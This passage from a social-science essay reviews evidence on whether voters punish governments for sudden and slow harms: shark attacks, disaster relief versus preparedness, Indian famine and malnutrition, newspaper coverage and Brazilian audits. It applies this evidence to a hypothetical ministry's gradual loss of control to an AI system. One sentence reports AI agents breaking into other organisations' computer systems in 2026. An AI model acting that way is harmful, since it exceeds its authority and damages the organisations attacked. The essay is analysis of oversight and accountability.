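In one example, a good government has quality 1.5, a poor one has quality 1, and the outcome voters see is (quality − disaster severity)^k. In the standard model, k = 1, and the gap between the two governments' outcomes is 0.5 however severe the disaster. With k = ½, a disaster of severity 0.75 widens the gap from 0.22 to 0.37, so voters learn more about the government's quality from the outcome. With k = 3/2, the same disaster narrows the gap from 0.84 to 0.52, and voters learn less. Sensible voters should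 therefore react to the disaster whenever k is not 1, and researchers have no general reason to assume that it is exactly 1.

The argument is about what evidence can prove, and it does not show that voters reasoned this way after any particular storm. It also applies better to some events than to others. A drought may reveal whether a government manages water well, and Wilson's response to the sharks might have shown voters something about his competence. Voters can't learn anything about a governor from a football result, which is why Fowler and Montagnes think the football studies are the best possible evidence of irrational voting, but that evidence is now weak.

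### Missed punishment

Most of these studies test whether voters punish a government for something it did not do. A slow harm, such as the one in the hypothetical ministry, raises the opposite worry, that voters will fail to punish a government for something it did. The shark and football tests cannot detect that failure, because an electorate that re-elected every incumbent regardless of performance would pass them. Fowler and Montagnes suggest that accountability may work better than the earlier studies implied, but their evidence only supports the view that voters may wrongly blame governments less often than people feared.

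False punishment would also do limited damage at the sizes reported. Suppose a governing party's vote typically swings by 5 points between elections for reasons it cannot control, and football results add independent shocks of 1.5 points. The total swing becomes about 5.2 points. This weakens the reward for governing well by only about 4%, whereas missed punishment can remove it altogether.

Blind retrospection might even help with harms whose cause is hard to find, since voters who punish any bad times don't have to identify who caused them. But they do have to feel worse off. If people grow richer while losing influence, as Kulveit and colleagues warned could happen, these voters would reward the governments in power at the time.

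Achen and Bartels, better known for their result on shark attacks, also looked for an electoral response to the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed roughly 675,000 Americans, and found none. This is the nearest thing to a test of whether voters fail to punish governments when they should, since Achen and Bartels thought a reasonable electorate could have held its leaders to account for the pandemic. Fowler and Hall objected that this lets any result count against voters, who are wrong to react to sharks and wrong not to react to influenza. The objection is fair as far as voters' rationality goes, but Achen and Bartels's explanation is still worth taking seriously. They argue that people's suffering rarely affects elections until politicians or organised groups present it as a political problem, and nobody did so with the pandemic. One null result cannot prove this, but if a catastrophe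 that reached almost every town went unpunished, voters are unlikely to punish a gradual loss of influence that nobody has made into an issue.

Such a harm might still come to light in the way Ashworth and colleagues' hurricane example suggests, where a careless governor keeps her job as easily as a careful one until the storm arrives. In the ministry, the equivalent would be a month in which the AI system failed and the 400 remaining staff had to decide every claim by hand. Voters would then see how little capacity was left, but they would see it under whichever party happened to be in office that month, after years in which voters had punished neither party for reducing it.

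## How memory fades and why prevention earns few votes

A voter who has noticed a harm still has to remember it on election day, which may be years away. Most of what researchers know about this comes from studies of how voters respond to the economy. In American presidential elections, the economy in the final year of a term is strongly related to the vote, while the economy in the first three years has almost no relationship to it. The president's party won by a landslide in the boom years of 1964 and 1984 and lost heavily in the recession years of 1980 and 2008. Healy and Lenz (2014) point out that this makes elections partly a matter of luck, because chance largely determines whether growth is rising or falling in a given year. They think Walter Mondale would probably have beaten Ronald Reagan in 1984 if the severe recession of 1981–82 had come two years later.

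### Judging four years by the last one

Voters do not seem to want to judge presidents this way. Most of those Healy and Lenz surveyed said they weighed all four years about equally, with only slightly more weight on recent ones. In experiments, Healy and Lenz then showed people graphs of the economy during Jimmy Carter's term and Bill Clinton's first, without naming the presidents. People consistently preferred Clinton's economy because his term ended well and Carter's ended badly, although Carter's had higher total growth and higher income throughout.

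According to Lenz (2014), in *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth*, voters give extra weight to the election year because they replace a hard question with an easier one without noticing. Psychologists have found the same habit in patients, who remember a colonoscopy as less painful if the doctor adds a period of mild pain at the end. Voters want to know how much incomes grew over four years, but news organisations rarely report that figure, so voters use the latest figures instead. When the researchers gave people the total for the whole term, the extra weight on the election year disappeared.

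In a 2012 YouGov survey, Lenz looked for the same habit outside the laboratory. He asked Americans to rate the economy in each year of Barack Obama's presidency, "these days", and over the whole period since 2008. On a four-point scale, a rating one point better for "these days" went with a rating 0.44 points better for the whole period, compared with 0.15 for 2011. Lenz acknowledged that some people may have taken "these days" to cover much of Obama's term, so the true gap may be smaller. But if the last year counts three times as much as each earlier one, it carries half the total weight in a four-year term, and a government gains more from a one-point improvement in the final year than from a two-point improvement in the second.

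Huber, Hill and Lenz (2012), in *Sources of Bias in Retrospective Decision Making*, found a similar bias in games much simpler than politics. Participants received payments from an "allocator" and then decided whether to keep or replace it. They had the information and a financial reason to weigh all the payments equally. Participants who learned of the vote only shortly before it still gave recent payments too much weight, and a prompt to think about recent performance had a similar effect. Candidates can give voters such prompts in a real campaign.

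Later studies give a somewhat better picture of voters' judgement. In eleven experiments, Hart and Matthews (2023) let people form their judgements freely as results came in, and found a clear bias towards recent results but little support for blind retrospection. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2024) studied 595 elections in 70 countries between 1960 and 2020 and found that growth in the best year of a term helped the government even more than growth in the election year did. Voters may therefore remember both an outstanding year and the most recent one.

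When a harm grows slowly, no single year stands out. In the hypothetical ministry's second term, the AI system's share of decisions rose from 10% to 50%. If it rose by the same amount every year, a voter who looked only at the latest change would see 10 points, a quarter of the rise over the term. A bias towards recent results could help a voter who judged the level instead, since a slow harm is at its worst at the end of the term. But she would need to know the starting level, and people get used to gradual change. The remedy from the experiments would be to publish the change over the whole term. For economic growth, this only means adding up existing figures, but the ministry would have to start recording the AI system's share of decisions before anyone thought it mattered.

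### How long gratitude lasts

German election results give a rough idea of how quickly voters forget. In August 2002 the Elbe flooded, and the government responded with a huge aid programme a few weeks before a federal election. Bechtel and Hainmueller, in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude* (2011), compared changes in the governing party's vote in flooded areas with changes elsewhere. They estimated that the aid gained the party 7 percentage points in 2002, and that about a quarter of this gain lasted until the 2005 election and none until 2009. They chose this case as an upper limit, because few policies are so generous or so well timed.

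If the gain shrank at a steady rate between 2002 and 2005, it halved every year and a half. The ministry's mistake, which cut off home care for four hundred people, came two years before the election. If anger faded at the same speed, the government would face only about 40% of the punishment it would have faced the day after the mistake. Anger may last longer than gratitude, however. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the federal government sent more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, yet the president's party lost heavily in 2006 and 2008. Voters may have remembered the botched early response, although the Iraq war and the financial crisis also hurt the party.

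### Relief wins votes and preparedness does not

Voters usually reward a government for disaster relief, even if the reward fades. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found no similar reward for spending before a disaster to reduce its damage.

They combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in almost all of the 3,141 US counties with records of federal spending and disaster damage. Relief spending included compensation for lost crops and money for clearing debris, while preparedness spending included flood defences, emergency planning and training. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national changes from one election to the next. This tested whether the president's party did better in a county when that county had received more money than usual in the three years before the vote.

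Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points in the county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. The estimated effect of preparedness spending was slightly negative, and the margin of error ruled out an effect close to that of relief. Presidents also sent more relief to counties that had supported them, which could make relief look more effective than it was, although the estimates adjust for each county's previous vote.

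Healy and Malhotra estimated the value of the preparedness spending that voters were ignoring. A 1% rise in this spending over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a term, so the reduction saved about $49 million. The extra spending was $6.7 million, so each dollar saved $7.37 within one term. Flood defences last longer than that, so the researchers added savings from later terms, reduced for interest and wear, and reached a total of about $15 per dollar spent. The usual margin of error around the 0.105% gives a range of roughly $3 to $27. New projects would probably save less than the average, because governments tend to start with the most urgent ones. Even so, prevention seems to have paid for itself several times over.

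The federal government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief between 1985 and 2004, and only $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending grew from $5 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68 in the three before the 2004 election. Over the same period, preparedness spending fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person, excluding fire department grants that mostly concerned terrorism.

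Healy and Malhotra also tested several explanations for why voters ignore preparedness. Voters did not reward even large projects, which are harder to miss than small ones. Projects that began and ended within one president's term earned no more votes than others, although it was clearer whom to thank for them. Relief won votes when it was paid to individuals, but not when it went to whole communities. This might explain the neglect of preparedness, which mostly pays for things that everybody shares. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the study could not determine whether voters would reward preparedness that benefited them personally.

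Forgetting did not explain the pattern in this study. Relief in the year before an election earned about as many votes as relief over the previous three years, which seems to conflict with the rapid fading in Germany. But the three-year total includes the final year, so the test could easily miss moderate forgetting.

### Why a sensible voter might distrust prevention

Sean Gailmard and John Patty showed in *Preventing Prevention* (2019) that even sensible voters could give officials little credit for prevention. A voter cannot see a disaster that prevention averted. If a government builds a flood wall and the town stays dry, the voter cannot tell whether the wall was essential or a waste of money. Some officials also gain from the spending itself, for example by giving contracts to friends, so the voter has reason to suspect any official who spends on prevention.

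A simplified example shows how strong this suspicion can be. Suppose 80% of officials are honest and build a wall only when the danger is real, which it is in one town in five. The other 20% profit from the contract and always build. Out of 100 officials, 16 honest and 20 dishonest ones will build a wall. A voter who sees a new wall and cannot judge the danger should therefore lower her estimate of the chance that her official is honest from 80% to 44%. If a typical challenger has an 80% chance of being honest, she should vote for the challenger.

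An honest official who expects voters to be suspicious of spending on a flood wall has a reason not to build one, even when she knows the town needs it. After a flood, she can spend freely because everybody can see the damage and the spending no longer counts against her. Voters' suspicion benefits them by discouraging dishonest officials from building useless walls, but it also leaves towns in real danger without protection.

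The suspicion grows as the danger becomes rarer. The chance that an official who builds a wall is honest is 67% if half of all towns need one, but only 17% if one town in twenty does. The penalty disappears if voters can check the danger themselves or trust somebody who has, because they then have no reason to think worse of the official for building the wall.

### Impatient or uninformed

Voters who aren't suspicious might still neglect prevention because they care little about benefits that arrive years later, or because they don't know that prevention works. Information could change the minds of uninformed voters but would do little for impatient ones.

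In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews raised a third possibility, that people discount distant benefits because they are less certain those benefits will arrive. In later work (2015), they found that support for long-term reforms depends on whether people trust the institutions that would carry them out. A voter may be willing to wait ten years for a benefit but doubt that the next three governments will keep the promise.

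Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and disaster relief. Without information about how well preparedness works, the median person gave it about $48 million. They told a random third of the sample that, according to experts, more preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, which raised the average amount for preparedness by about $5 million. The effect was similar among Republicans and Democrats and larger among people who cared less about the environment.

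In a second experiment, people judged a proposed dam that would reduce flood damage by about $20 million. The researchers varied its price at random. On a ten-point scale, support was less than half a point higher when the dam cost $2 million than when it cost $14 million. Support was about two-thirds of a point higher among the most patient third of people than among the least patient third, and the most patient third gave about $2 million more to preparedness in the budget question. Ignorance and impatience both seem to play a part, but neither explains much. The information effect may be close to the most a single message can achieve, since people read a very favourable figure immediately before they answered.

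Bechtel and Mannino found that people who had lived through a disaster were no more willing than others to pay for preparedness. This held whether they measured experience by people's own accounts or by records of damage where those people lived. A voter whose house has flooded knows that floods are bad, but she does not learn from this how much damage a better dam would have prevented.

Survey respondents also wanted to give preparedness almost half the money, but it received about 6% of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2004. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) found that voters want more money for both preparedness and relief, while legislators are readier to spend on relief. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on their work, argues that legislators could improve their chances of re-election by spending more on preparedness.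 The county results give legislators reason to doubt this. Voters can sincerely support a flood wall in a survey without caring enough to change their vote, so legislators may have misread what voters want but still be right about what wins elections.

### Safeguards against a failure that never comes

Safeguards on AI systems are a form of prevention. In the ministry, they would include keeping experienced staff in practice, checking the system's decisions regularly and signing a contract that lets the minister switch to another supplier. If these safeguards work, voters see the larger budget but not the harm that was avoided.

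A rough calculation suggests that a minister might gain little from the safeguards. Suppose that without them the system has a 5% chance of failing badly in any four-year term, and that a failure would lose the governing party 10 percentage points if the election were the next day. If anger halves every year and a half, a failure at a random time in the term would lose the party about 4.6 points on average by election day. Multiplying this by the 5% chance makes the safeguards worth about 0.23 points to the party. By comparison, raising relief from $1 to $10 per person was worth 0.77 points in the American counties. The safeguards would be worth even less to her if some of the harm appeared only after the election, which the calculation ignores.

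Voters would also have good reason to be suspicious, as in Gailmard and Patty's argument. Firms that sell audits profit from fear of AI failures, and caseworkers keep their jobs if the ministry decides it needs them. Experts disagree about how serious the danger is, so a voter can't easily find someone she trusts to assess it. Floods happen often enough for researchers to estimate how much a dollar spent on flood defences saves. Nobody can yet make a similar estimate for safeguards against gradual loss of control, so governments lack the kind of figure that moved people in Bechtel and Mannino's experiment.

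Relief might even compete with safeguards. After the home-care mistake, the ministry could have sent each person affected a cheque. That kind of spending wins votes, but it would have left the ministry just as dependent on the system.

A visible failure can make voters care about prevention for a while. After Katrina, Californians voted by 64% to borrow $4.1 billion for flood control, including in areas that would gain little from it. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The questions may have differed, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a fall. Hurricane Betsy had led to a project to improve the city's levees in 1965, but its planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, three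 years after Katrina. A minister who wants safeguards to survive would therefore need to secure the money and contracts soon after a failure, while voters still care.

Governments may also be able to make prevention visible before a disaster. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave 57 American communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in the counties that took part than in others. Healy and Malhotra treat this only as a hint, because those counties may have differed in other ways. The ministry could do something similar by switching the AI system off for one announced day each year and publishing how many claims its staff decided by hand.

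## Sudden harms and slow harms

Switching off the ministry's AI system for one announced day would turn a gradual loss of skill into a single event on a known date. Indian democracy has faced hunger both as sudden famine and as chronic malnutrition lasting decades, and its experience shows how much the difference between sudden and slow harms can matter to voters.

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. His main evidence was a comparison of India and China. India had famines under British rule until 1943 but none after it became an independent democracy in 1947. China was doing better economically in many ways, but between 1958 and 1961 it had the largest famine on record, which Sen said killed nearly 30 million people. He thought disastrous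 policies went uncorrected for three years because China had no opposition parties, free newspapers or multiparty elections to challenge them. The economist Utsa Patnaik disputes his figure in *The Republic of Hunger* (2004), and other scholars' estimates go as low as 16.5 million, but the comparison does not depend on the exact number.

### Why famines are easy to punish

Famine is hard to hide. Starving people crowd into towns to look for food, and a reporter can describe them without special knowledge. It is also a clear event, because food prices soar or wages collapse within months and everybody can compare this year with last year.

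*Democracies and Famines* (2016) summarises Sen's argument that opposition politicians can then criticise the government, and voters can remove it if it does nothing. Voters who know that relief is the government's job can judge its response without proof that it caused the drought, much as they can judge a governor by how well she prepared for a hurricane.

The government also knows what to do. According to a press profile that Kituuka (2010) reposted, Sen found that food production had not fallen in the 1943 Bengal famine. Prices had soared while farm wages lagged, so rural workers could not afford food. A government can prevent such a famine by paying people to work on public projects. Sen pointed out that India in 1973 and Botswana in the early 1980s were poor but still fed their people through terrible droughts. He said democracy's protective power is easiest to analyse in the case of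 famine.

### Newspapers, harvests and floods

Countries differ in many ways besides their politics, so Besley and Burgess (2002), in *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness*, compared 16 Indian states between 1958 and 1992. All the states had elections, but newspaper readership varied widely. Kerala's papers sold about 15 copies a day for every 100 people, and Bihar's sold two.

In their model, some politicians always help people in need, some never do, and others help only if it improves their chances of re-election. Suppose these groups make up 20%, 30% and 50% of politicians. A voter who learns that her government provided relief can rule out the second group, so the chance that it belongs to the first rises from 20% to 29%. She should re-elect that government even if she did not need relief herself, because she might need it next time. Politicians in the third group therefore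 work harder when more voters will hear about their work.

Besley and Burgess looked at how much food state governments distributed after poor harvests and how much they spent on relief after floods. They compared each state with itself over time and allowed for changes that affected all of India. Both responses were stronger where newspaper circulation was higher. When a harvest fell by 10%, food distribution rose by 1% in a state with median circulation and by 2.3% in a state at the 75th percentile. For floods, the estimated relief for each rupee of damaged crops was

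0.063 + 1.677 × newspaper copies per person.

At Bihar's average circulation, this gives about 0.10 rupees of relief, and at Kerala's about 0.32. Local-language newspapers accounted for the whole pattern. English and Hindi papers made no detectable difference, probably because they carried less news about individual state governments.

Voter turnout clearly mattered only for floods. At Orissa's average turnout of 45%, a rupee of damage brought about 0.05 rupees of relief, compared with 0.21 at Kerala's 78%. Besley and Burgess say that food distribution also responded more strongly where turnout was higher, but that estimate, though positive, was not statistically significant. Their best-known figures also seem to be wrong. They write that 1% more newspaper circulation goes with 2.4% more food distribution and 5.5% more relief spending, but their coefficients and averages imply about 0.3%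 and 0.7%.

Newspaper readers may also differ from other people in ways that put pressure on governments. States where schooling improved would have sold more newspapers and might have had more demanding voters, but the study did not adjust for literacy. Besley and Burgess replied that better schooling should have raised the influence of Hindi and English papers too. They also used newspaper ownership to isolate differences in circulation that disaster responses could not have caused. This made the estimated effect larger, but ownership predicted circulation only weakly, so the test adds limited support.

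### Disputed famines

Critics of Sen's rule dispute what counts as a famine. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, challenged the rule with the case of Bihar in 1966–67, when India had both elections and a free press. Sen's defenders can answer that relief averted a famine there, a view that Jean Drèze reassessed in *Famine Prevention in India*. Sen's rule covers only "substantial" famines, so it is compatible with either view of Bihar.

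The definition of democracy is just as contested. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) argued that Zimbabwe was a fair test of the theory because voters could still remove President Robert Mugabe, and newspapers, though harassed, would have reported a famine. If scholars call a country democratic until it has a famine and undemocratic afterwards, the theory becomes true by definition.

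Recent famines fit the rule. The UN-backed body that classifies food crises confirmed famines in Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017, Sudan in 2024 and Gaza in 2025. In each case, the people who starved could not vote out whoever controlled their food supply. But all four places were also at war, which alone could explain the famines. Famines have also become rare in general. Ó Gráda (2007) noted in *The Ripple that Drowns?* that when harvests failed in southern Africa in 2002 and Niger in 2005, public action, markets and food aid limited deaths. A democracy's avoiding famine today is therefore weaker evidence for Sen's claim than India's avoiding it in the 1950s. His claim is more convincing as a strong tendency than as a law, and the differences between Indian states suggest that his mechanism is real.

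### The hunger that elections left alone

In *Starvation and India's Democracy* (2007), the political scientist Dan Banik examined how much hunger a democracy can tolerate. He studied several places, including Kalahandi, a district of Orissa notorious across India for starvation deaths. Reporters and opposition politicians drew attention to the deaths, as Sen's argument would predict, but people continued to die. The deaths were scattered over many villages and years, and officials could attribute each one to disease. *Democracy vis a vis famine and famine vis a vis starvation*, published by the Indian communist party CPIML, reported that the public food system did not work for the starving in the worst-hit parts of Orissa. It also noted that Sen had warned against believing that democracy solves the problem of hunger.

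Far more Indians suffer from chronic malnutrition. According to India Together, a national survey in 1992–93 found that about half of Indian children were undernourished, judging by weight for age, which was about twice the level in sub-Saharan Africa. Yet the subject hardly came up in elections. The 2019–21 survey still found about 32% of young children underweight. The two surveys measured children slightly differently, but the improvement is real, and it took a generation and many changes of government.

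Drèze and Sen estimated in 1989 that this kind of slow deprivation caused about 3.9 million extra deaths a year in India. They took the gap between India's death rate of 12 per 1,000 people and China's rate of 7, and applied it to India's population of 781 million. Every eight years, these extra deaths exceeded the death toll of China's famine. Malnutrition was only one cause, along with poor health care and sanitation. No Indian government fell because of these deaths.

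Chronic malnutrition lacks each feature that makes famine easy to punish. A malnourished child may just look small, especially if the neighbours' children are small too, and if she dies, the cause is usually an infection that a better-fed child would have survived. The problem has no starting date, decades of governments from several parties share the blame, and the remedy combines food, clean water and health care over many years.

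In *Democracy and Right to Food*, Drèze (2004) argued that India could make progress through the courts, democratic politics and changes in public perception. He elsewhere described malnutrition as a "silent emergency". As an example of how little Indian democracy responds to the poor, he pointed out that the country had accumulated nearly 70 million tonnes of grain while people went hungry. Similarly, governments in the states that Besley and Burgess studied sent help after floods and bad harvests, but the amounts of food and relief bore no relation to how many people were poor.

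### How quickly the unusual becomes normal

People may also stop seeing a slow harm as a change. In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named this problem "shifting baseline syndrome". He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treated the stocks it found at the start of its career as normal, so nobody noticed how much had disappeared over a century.

People's sense of normal weather can shift much faster than one generation replaces another. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, analysed 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the United States between 2014 and 2016. They counted posts about the weather in each county and week, and compared temperatures with those of the same week in the 1980s. People posted more when the weather was unusual for their area and season.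 But when a county had been unusually cold for more than five consecutive years, the cold no longer prompted extra posts. People seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to years two to four.

Moore and colleagues also measured how positive or negative people's other posts were. Extreme temperatures still made people more negative after five to ten years, long after they had stopped mentioning the weather. They had got used to the cold or heat but, at least by this measure, suffered no less from it. The evidence is weaker for heat, because those results were less precise and came only from humid places.

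The same habit would hide the decline in the index of public services described earlier, which falls by half a point a year. Suppose voters take its average level from two to eight years ago as normal. That average is about the level of five years ago, so the index would seem only about 2.5 points below normal, even after 40 years, when it had fallen 20 points. With random yearly swings of 5 points, it would even look better than normal in about a third of years. Updating the standard is fairer to a new government, but if the standard updates by itself, everyone can forget the decline.

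Evidence about how Twitter users react to weather may not apply to how voters react to politics. Moore and colleagues warn that people may not get used to storms, floods and wildfires in the same way. Those events differ from gradual warming much as famine differs from malnutrition. The researchers also warn that the link between noticing the weather and supporting climate policy is not simple.

### Turning a trend into an event

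The way a trend is shown can change how serious it seems. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 799 Americans a graph of an imaginary town's winters from 1939 to 2019. Half saw the average temperature each year, while the others saw only whether the town's lake had frozen. The trend was equally strong in both graphs. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), gives the difference as 0.4 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.26 to 0.54. A later test with data from five real lakes produced a similar gap.

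Liu and colleagues think that yes-or-no data creates the illusion of a sudden break. In another experiment, 73% of people saw a break in the lake's history and 56% saw one in the temperatures, although neither contained one. A statistical model that looked for breaks also detected false ones. Ordinary yearly swings can hide a gradual rise in temperature, but a run of winters without ice looks like a change.

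These ratings may not translate into votes. The participants saw 80 years of data in one sitting, with no other problems to weigh against it, while voters live through a trend one year at a time. Messages that work in one study also often do less in the next. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) repeated earlier tests of three well-known ways to communicate about climate change and found limited evidence that they persuade people. Still, Liu and colleagues' advice to define a clear threshold for unacceptable conditions in advance is sound, because crossing a threshold, unlike an illusory break in a graph, is a real event that happens on a particular date.

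Gradual loss of control, as in the hypothetical ministry, mostly resembles malnutrition.

| | Famine | Chronic malnutrition | The ministry's loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people see | Starving people and soaring prices | Children who are small for their age | Faster answers to their claims |
| Clear event | Yes, within months | No | No, except for failures such as the home-care mistake |
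| Who is to blame | The government in charge of relief | Many governments over decades | Both parties and the supplier |
| Remedy | Food, cash or paid work | Years of better food, sanitation and health care | Rebuilding skills that become harder to recover each year |

Some parts of AI loss of control look more like famine than malnutrition. When AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026, there were dates, victims and companies to name. Loss of control would also affect rich and influential people, whereas malnutrition mostly affects people politicians already neglect. But loss of control is harder for elections to punish in that experts don't agree on how serious it is or how to measure it. They do agree that underweight children are a problem, and they can measure it by weighing them.

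India eventually made part of its slow emergency easier to notice. After activists went to court in 2001, the Supreme Court ordered states to serve cooked lunches in government primary schools. A parent can't easily tell whether her child is getting enough protein, but she can tell whether the school served lunch today, and she knows who was supposed to provide it. Before the 2014 election, parties were competing over food security, which Drèze, in *The food security debate in India*, called a breakthrough of sorts in a country that had long accepted malnutrition as natural. The government that passed a national food law in 2013 still lost that election badly, so any credit voters gave it for the law did not outweigh their other complaints.

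The ministry could do something similar by giving every claimant the right to have a qualified person decide her claim within a month. If it refused her this, it would break a promise to a particular person. Parliament could also require the ministry to keep at least 3,000 staff who pass a yearly test in judging claims by hand. In the hypothetical case, the number fell from 6,000 to 400 over twelve years. If it fell steadily, it would drop below 3,000 in the seventh year, under the Blues and less than two years before an election. Voters would then have an event and a party to blame. The remedy would also still be fairly cheap, because thousands of experienced staff would remain to train new ones.

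India's history also shows the limits of thresholds. From 1880, British India's Famine Codes told local officials to watch for large drops in food production and rises in food prices, and to respond with food, public works and relief centres. Major famines still followed in 1896–97, 1899–1900 and 1943. Besley and Burgess suggest that the codes became effective only after independence, when officials answered to elected governments and a growing local press reported on them. A threshold for the ministry would likewise need someone outside the ministry to check the count and publicise a breach. A later government could lower the threshold, but only openly, on a particular day and with a minister's signature.

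## News coverage and the punishment of incumbents

Journalists are usually the outsiders who check a ministry's figures and publicise a breach. Besley and Burgess's study of Indian states could not fully separate the effect of newspapers on disaster relief from the effect of the people who chose to buy them. The effect of news coverage is easier to isolate in the United States, because how much news Americans get about their own member of Congress depends partly on an accident of geography.

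### Where newspapers and districts overlap

A newspaper writes more about a member of the House of Representatives when more of its readers live in her district. Newspapers sell mainly around their home cities, while states draw district boundaries for reasons that have little to do with newspapers. Some districts therefore match a paper's market closely, and others cut across several. Snyder and Strömberg (2008), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, a working paper that the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2010, measured the match in each county by adding up, over all the newspapers sold there,

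congruence = (paper's share of the county's sales) × (share of the paper's readers who live in the district).

In north-western Missouri, 93% of the *St. Joseph News-Press*'s readers lived in the local district, compared with 18% of the *Kansas City Star*'s. A county where the *News-Press* outsold the *Star* three to one would have a congruence of 0.74. If the *Star* outsold the *News-Press* three to one, it would be 0.37.

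The researchers counted articles in 161 newspapers between 1991 and 2002. A typical paper printed about 100 articles a year on a representative, and raising the share of its readers who lived in her district from none to all added about 50. A rise in congruence from zero to one also increased the share of people who could name a House candidate by about 30 percentage points. Only 31% of all those surveyed could name one. The effect held when the researchers compared voters in the same race, and when new boundaries moved a county into a district that its papers covered more or less heavily than the old one. People in congruent areas were no better at naming a senator or saying which party controlled the House, which suggests that they were not simply more interested in politics.

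Representatives from the most congruent districts also appeared at congressional hearings 46% more often than those from the least congruent. They often appeared to ask for money for local projects. The gap between how Republican and Democratic representatives voted was about 25% smaller in the most congruent districts. Federal spending per person was about 10% higher in the most congruent counties, but the evidence for this effect is the weakest. When the researchers looked only at counties whose congruence changed with new boundaries, the difference fell to between 3% and 5% and was barely distinguishable from zero. They suggest that earlier Congresses had already committed much of the money.

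All these figures compare a perfect match with no match. Congruence typically varies between districts by about 0.24, so a more realistic difference is about 7 points in name recall and 2.4% in federal spending. The working paper's conclusion mistakenly gives this variation as 0.45, which is the average congruence, making the typical effects look almost twice as large.

More coverage did not reduce incumbents' votes on average. Their electoral advantage was about 1 point larger in congruent areas, perhaps because half of those surveyed had read about the incumbent and only 15% had read about the challenger. Coverage seems to have disciplined representatives mostly in advance, by giving them a reason to do things, largely local ones, that would look good in the local paper. A county that gains federal money may gain it at another county's expense, and a representative whose constituents judge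 her by new roads has no extra reason to ask how a national ministry decides claims.

### Audits on the radio

Researchers have looked to Brazil for evidence that voters remove officials after bad news. Starting in 2003, the federal government picked municipalities by lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for about ten days to check how the mayor had spent federal money since 2001. It then posted a summary of the findings online and gave it to the media. In one town in Bahia, auditors found that the municipality had paid R$5 million for a road worth about R$1 million. The contractor had given the mayor an apartment.

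In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan counted the cases of rigged procurement, diverted funds and inflated prices in each audit report. They then compared first-term mayors whose audits came out before the 2004 election with those who had the same number of violations but whose audits came out afterwards. The lottery decided the timing, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

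On average, the audits made no significant difference to whether mayors won re-election, but the effect depended on what the reports found. Two violations lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, from about 41%, and three lowered it by almost 14. In municipalities with one local radio station, two violations lowered it by 11 points, while a clean report raised it by 17. Ferraz and Finan concluded that voters already expected some corruption, so they punished only mayors who were more corrupt than expected and rewarded those who were less corrupt.

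The lottery did not determine which towns had corrupt mayors or radio stations, and towns with radio may differ in other ways. The estimates barely changed when the researchers controlled for education, population and political competition, but they are based on only 373 mayors, split into small groups.

A study of municipal spending audits in Mexico provides some support. In *Publicising Malfeasance*, Larreguy, Marshall and Snyder (2020) found that each additional local radio or television station increased voters' punishment of serious misuse of funds, and their reward for a clean record, by up to 1 percentage point of the vote. The effect was larger where most of a station's audience lived inside the municipality, the broadcasting equivalent of congruence.

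### Why leaflets did less

Campaigners concluded that they should tell voters how their politicians had performed, but Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, found no evidence overall that typical nonpartisan campaigns of this kind change how people vote. They ran coordinated randomised trials in six developing countries. Separate teams gave voters information about incumbents, for example by leaflet or text message, and agreed before seeing any data how they would combine the results.

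One of the trials took place in Brazil, so the difference is not simply between countries. For *Norms versus Action*, Boas, Hidalgo and Melo (2019) gave voters in the state of Pernambuco leaflets that showed whether official auditors had approved or rejected their mayor's accounts. In a survey, voters said they would punish a hypothetical mayor with rejected accounts, but the leaflets had no detectable effect on whether they voted for their own mayor.

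Part of the gap may arise because Ferraz and Finan measured who won, while the trials measured individual votes. Suppose the margin between a mayor and her challenger typically varies by 15 points from one race to another. Then a shift of only about 2.7 points in the margin would cut her chance of winning by 7 percentage points, and it would take just one voter in 75 switching sides to produce that shift. A trial that compares a few thousand voters could easily miss a change of that size.

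Voters' prior beliefs also matter. In the Mexican trial, leaflets about misspending helped the incumbent party where voters had expected worse. But prior beliefs cannot be the whole explanation, because the coordinated trials analysed good and bad news separately and found no average effect of either.

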